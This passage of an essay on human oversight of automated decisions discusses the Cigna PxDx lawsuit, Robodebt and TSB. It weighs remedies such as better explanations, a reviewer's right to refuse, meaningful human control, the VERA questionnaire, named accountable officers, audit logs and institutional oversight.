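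The lawsuit has not settled any of this. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of using PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, along with other claims by three of them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he agreed with Cigna that those three lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can't easily tell whether a program, a doctor or both denied their claims, and the insurer holds the records that would show this.

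By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action. The trial is due to begin on 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

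A law that simply required a doctor to approve every denial would not have prevented what the reporters described, because a doctor did approve every one.

### Giving the reviewer reasons and the power to refuse

With the kind of explanations Buchanan wanted, the clerk could no longer plead ignorance, but she could still say she had no time to read them or no authority to act on them.

Explanations have helped less in experiments than Buchanan might have hoped. Green reviewed studies up to 2021 and found that explanations often failed to help people spot a system's mistakes, and could make them trust it more even when it was wrong. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

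One likely reason is that most explanations are arguments for the output. "Undeclared wages of €9,000" explains a flag but also makes the claimant sound guilty. "Matched on name and date of birth; addresses differ" gives the clerk something to check and a reason to disagree. Another approach is to make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation, for example by having them decide for themselves before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice with such designs. Participants liked these designs least, and a manager who counts letters would probably dislike them too.

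A clerk who disagrees with a system must also be able to act on her disagreement. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, but this doesn't help if doing so damages her career. A protected right to refuse would forbid the ministry to punish her for declining to act on an output, if she did so in good faith and gave a written reason. She could then no longer say that she had no choice. Colleen Taylor, who could only warn her superiors about Robodebt, could have used such a right to stop working on the debts she thought were false.

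There is little direct evidence on whether officials would use a right to refuse. Workers in many countries can already refuse work that puts them in serious danger, but they have a strong reason to protect themselves, whereas a clerk would be refusing for the sake of a stranger. The right also doesn't help when the clerk sees nothing wrong, and if automation bias is the main problem, she will rarely think of refusing.

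### Finding someone who can answer

Some remedies involve people besides the last person in the process. Philosophers and lawyers debating autonomous weapons began to ask for "meaningful human control", and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Their second, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for it.

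The benefits office fails both conditions. The ministry's reason for accusing people is that they have cheated, but the program responds to mismatched records and would flag the claimant again next year however honest she was. As for tracing, the vendor's programmers understand how the matching rule goes wrong but think the decisions belong to the ministry. The minister accepts that they do but doesn't know about the namesakes. The clerk has neither the understanding nor the power, so adding her signature at the end doesn't combine knowledge and authority in one person.

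Under this account, having "a human in the loop" is no excuse, because that person may control nothing that matters. The account also allows people to exercise control at the design stage, so nobody has to approve each letter. But it is a philosophical definition that gives no way to measure control, so a ministry could claim to satisfy it with little risk of being proved wrong. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since some of the Australian officials understood what averaging did.

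Adensamer and colleagues offer a more practical test, a questionnaire called VERA. They argue that "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making", and VERA is designed to find where an organisation breaks this rule. Its users list who decided to introduce a system, who runs it, who must answer when it goes wrong, and who can stop it or correct its data. The answers show which tasks belong to nobody and who must answer for something they can't change. In the benefits office, they would show that the clerk answers for false letters while only people far above her can stop the program. The pandemic prevented the researchers from trying VERA in real organisations, and a questionnaire can't make a ministry act on the answers. But a ministry that completed it before buying the program couldn't later claim that it hadn't known about the problem.

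A stricter version is to name one senior officer who answers for the system. British banks have worked this way since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and regulators can punish her if something goes wrong in her area that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank managed its main supplier properly.

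The arrangement removes two excuses that senior people at the Post Office could still offer, that the matter was somebody else's job and that they had relied on the experts. The officer can still argue that she took reasonable steps, and rightly so, since sometimes she will have. The danger is that the organisation names her only because it needs a name, and she becomes a better-paid scapegoat. She must therefore have the power to switch the system off. One fine doesn't show that named officers make systems safer, because banks differ from benefits offices in many ways and regulators have punished few senior managers for failures like this.

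Keeping records of who approved what is cheaper, and removes the excuse that nobody can now find out who did. But a record of a click shows only that somebody clicked, and if the ministry's log contains only the clerk's name, it will help the ministry to blame her. A useful log would also show how long she had the file open, how often she disagreed with the program, who set her target and who received warnings. The figure of 1.2 seconds from Cigna's own records was damaging because readers could learn from it about the arrangement as well as the doctors. Someone outside the organisation must also be able to see the log, or it may remain as little known as Fujitsu's list of errors.

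### Leaving some decisions to people

An organisation can also decide not to automate. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979, another law Newsom signed on 30 September, bars California's hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. AI may still give advice, and if a clinic gives a doctor only a few seconds to accept each piece of it, the law will do little more than stop the clinic from saying that the AI decided.

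A complete ban on using software for a decision would remove the excuse of only following the system. Officials would still have every excuse they had before computers, including orders from above and the number of people involved, and the ban would not make their decisions fair. Officials working from paper files can also confuse two people with the same name, though they are unlikely to do it thousands of times a year.

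A ministry could also automate only in the claimant's favour. The program would approve straightforward claims at once, and a person would investigate before anyone stopped a payment. Most of the program's mistakes would then cost the ministry money without causing anyone to lose a home. Cigna could do something similar, since paying matching claims automatically doesn't require it to reject the others in bulk. The clerk could no longer blame the program for an accusation, because she would have made it herself after looking at the evidence. But some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and a minister who bought the system to reduce fraud might find that hard to defend.

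Green would make the minister argue for such choices in public. He proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with "institutional oversight" in two stages. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that any human review it promises will work. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

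A ministry could collect this evidence without much difficulty by adding known false flags to its clerks' files and counting how many they caught. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. If the clerks caught only three in ten, the minister could no longer say she had assumed they were checking. But she could still withhold the figure from the people who had to approve the program, as Australian officials did with the legal advice on averaging, so someone outside the ministry would have to run the test.
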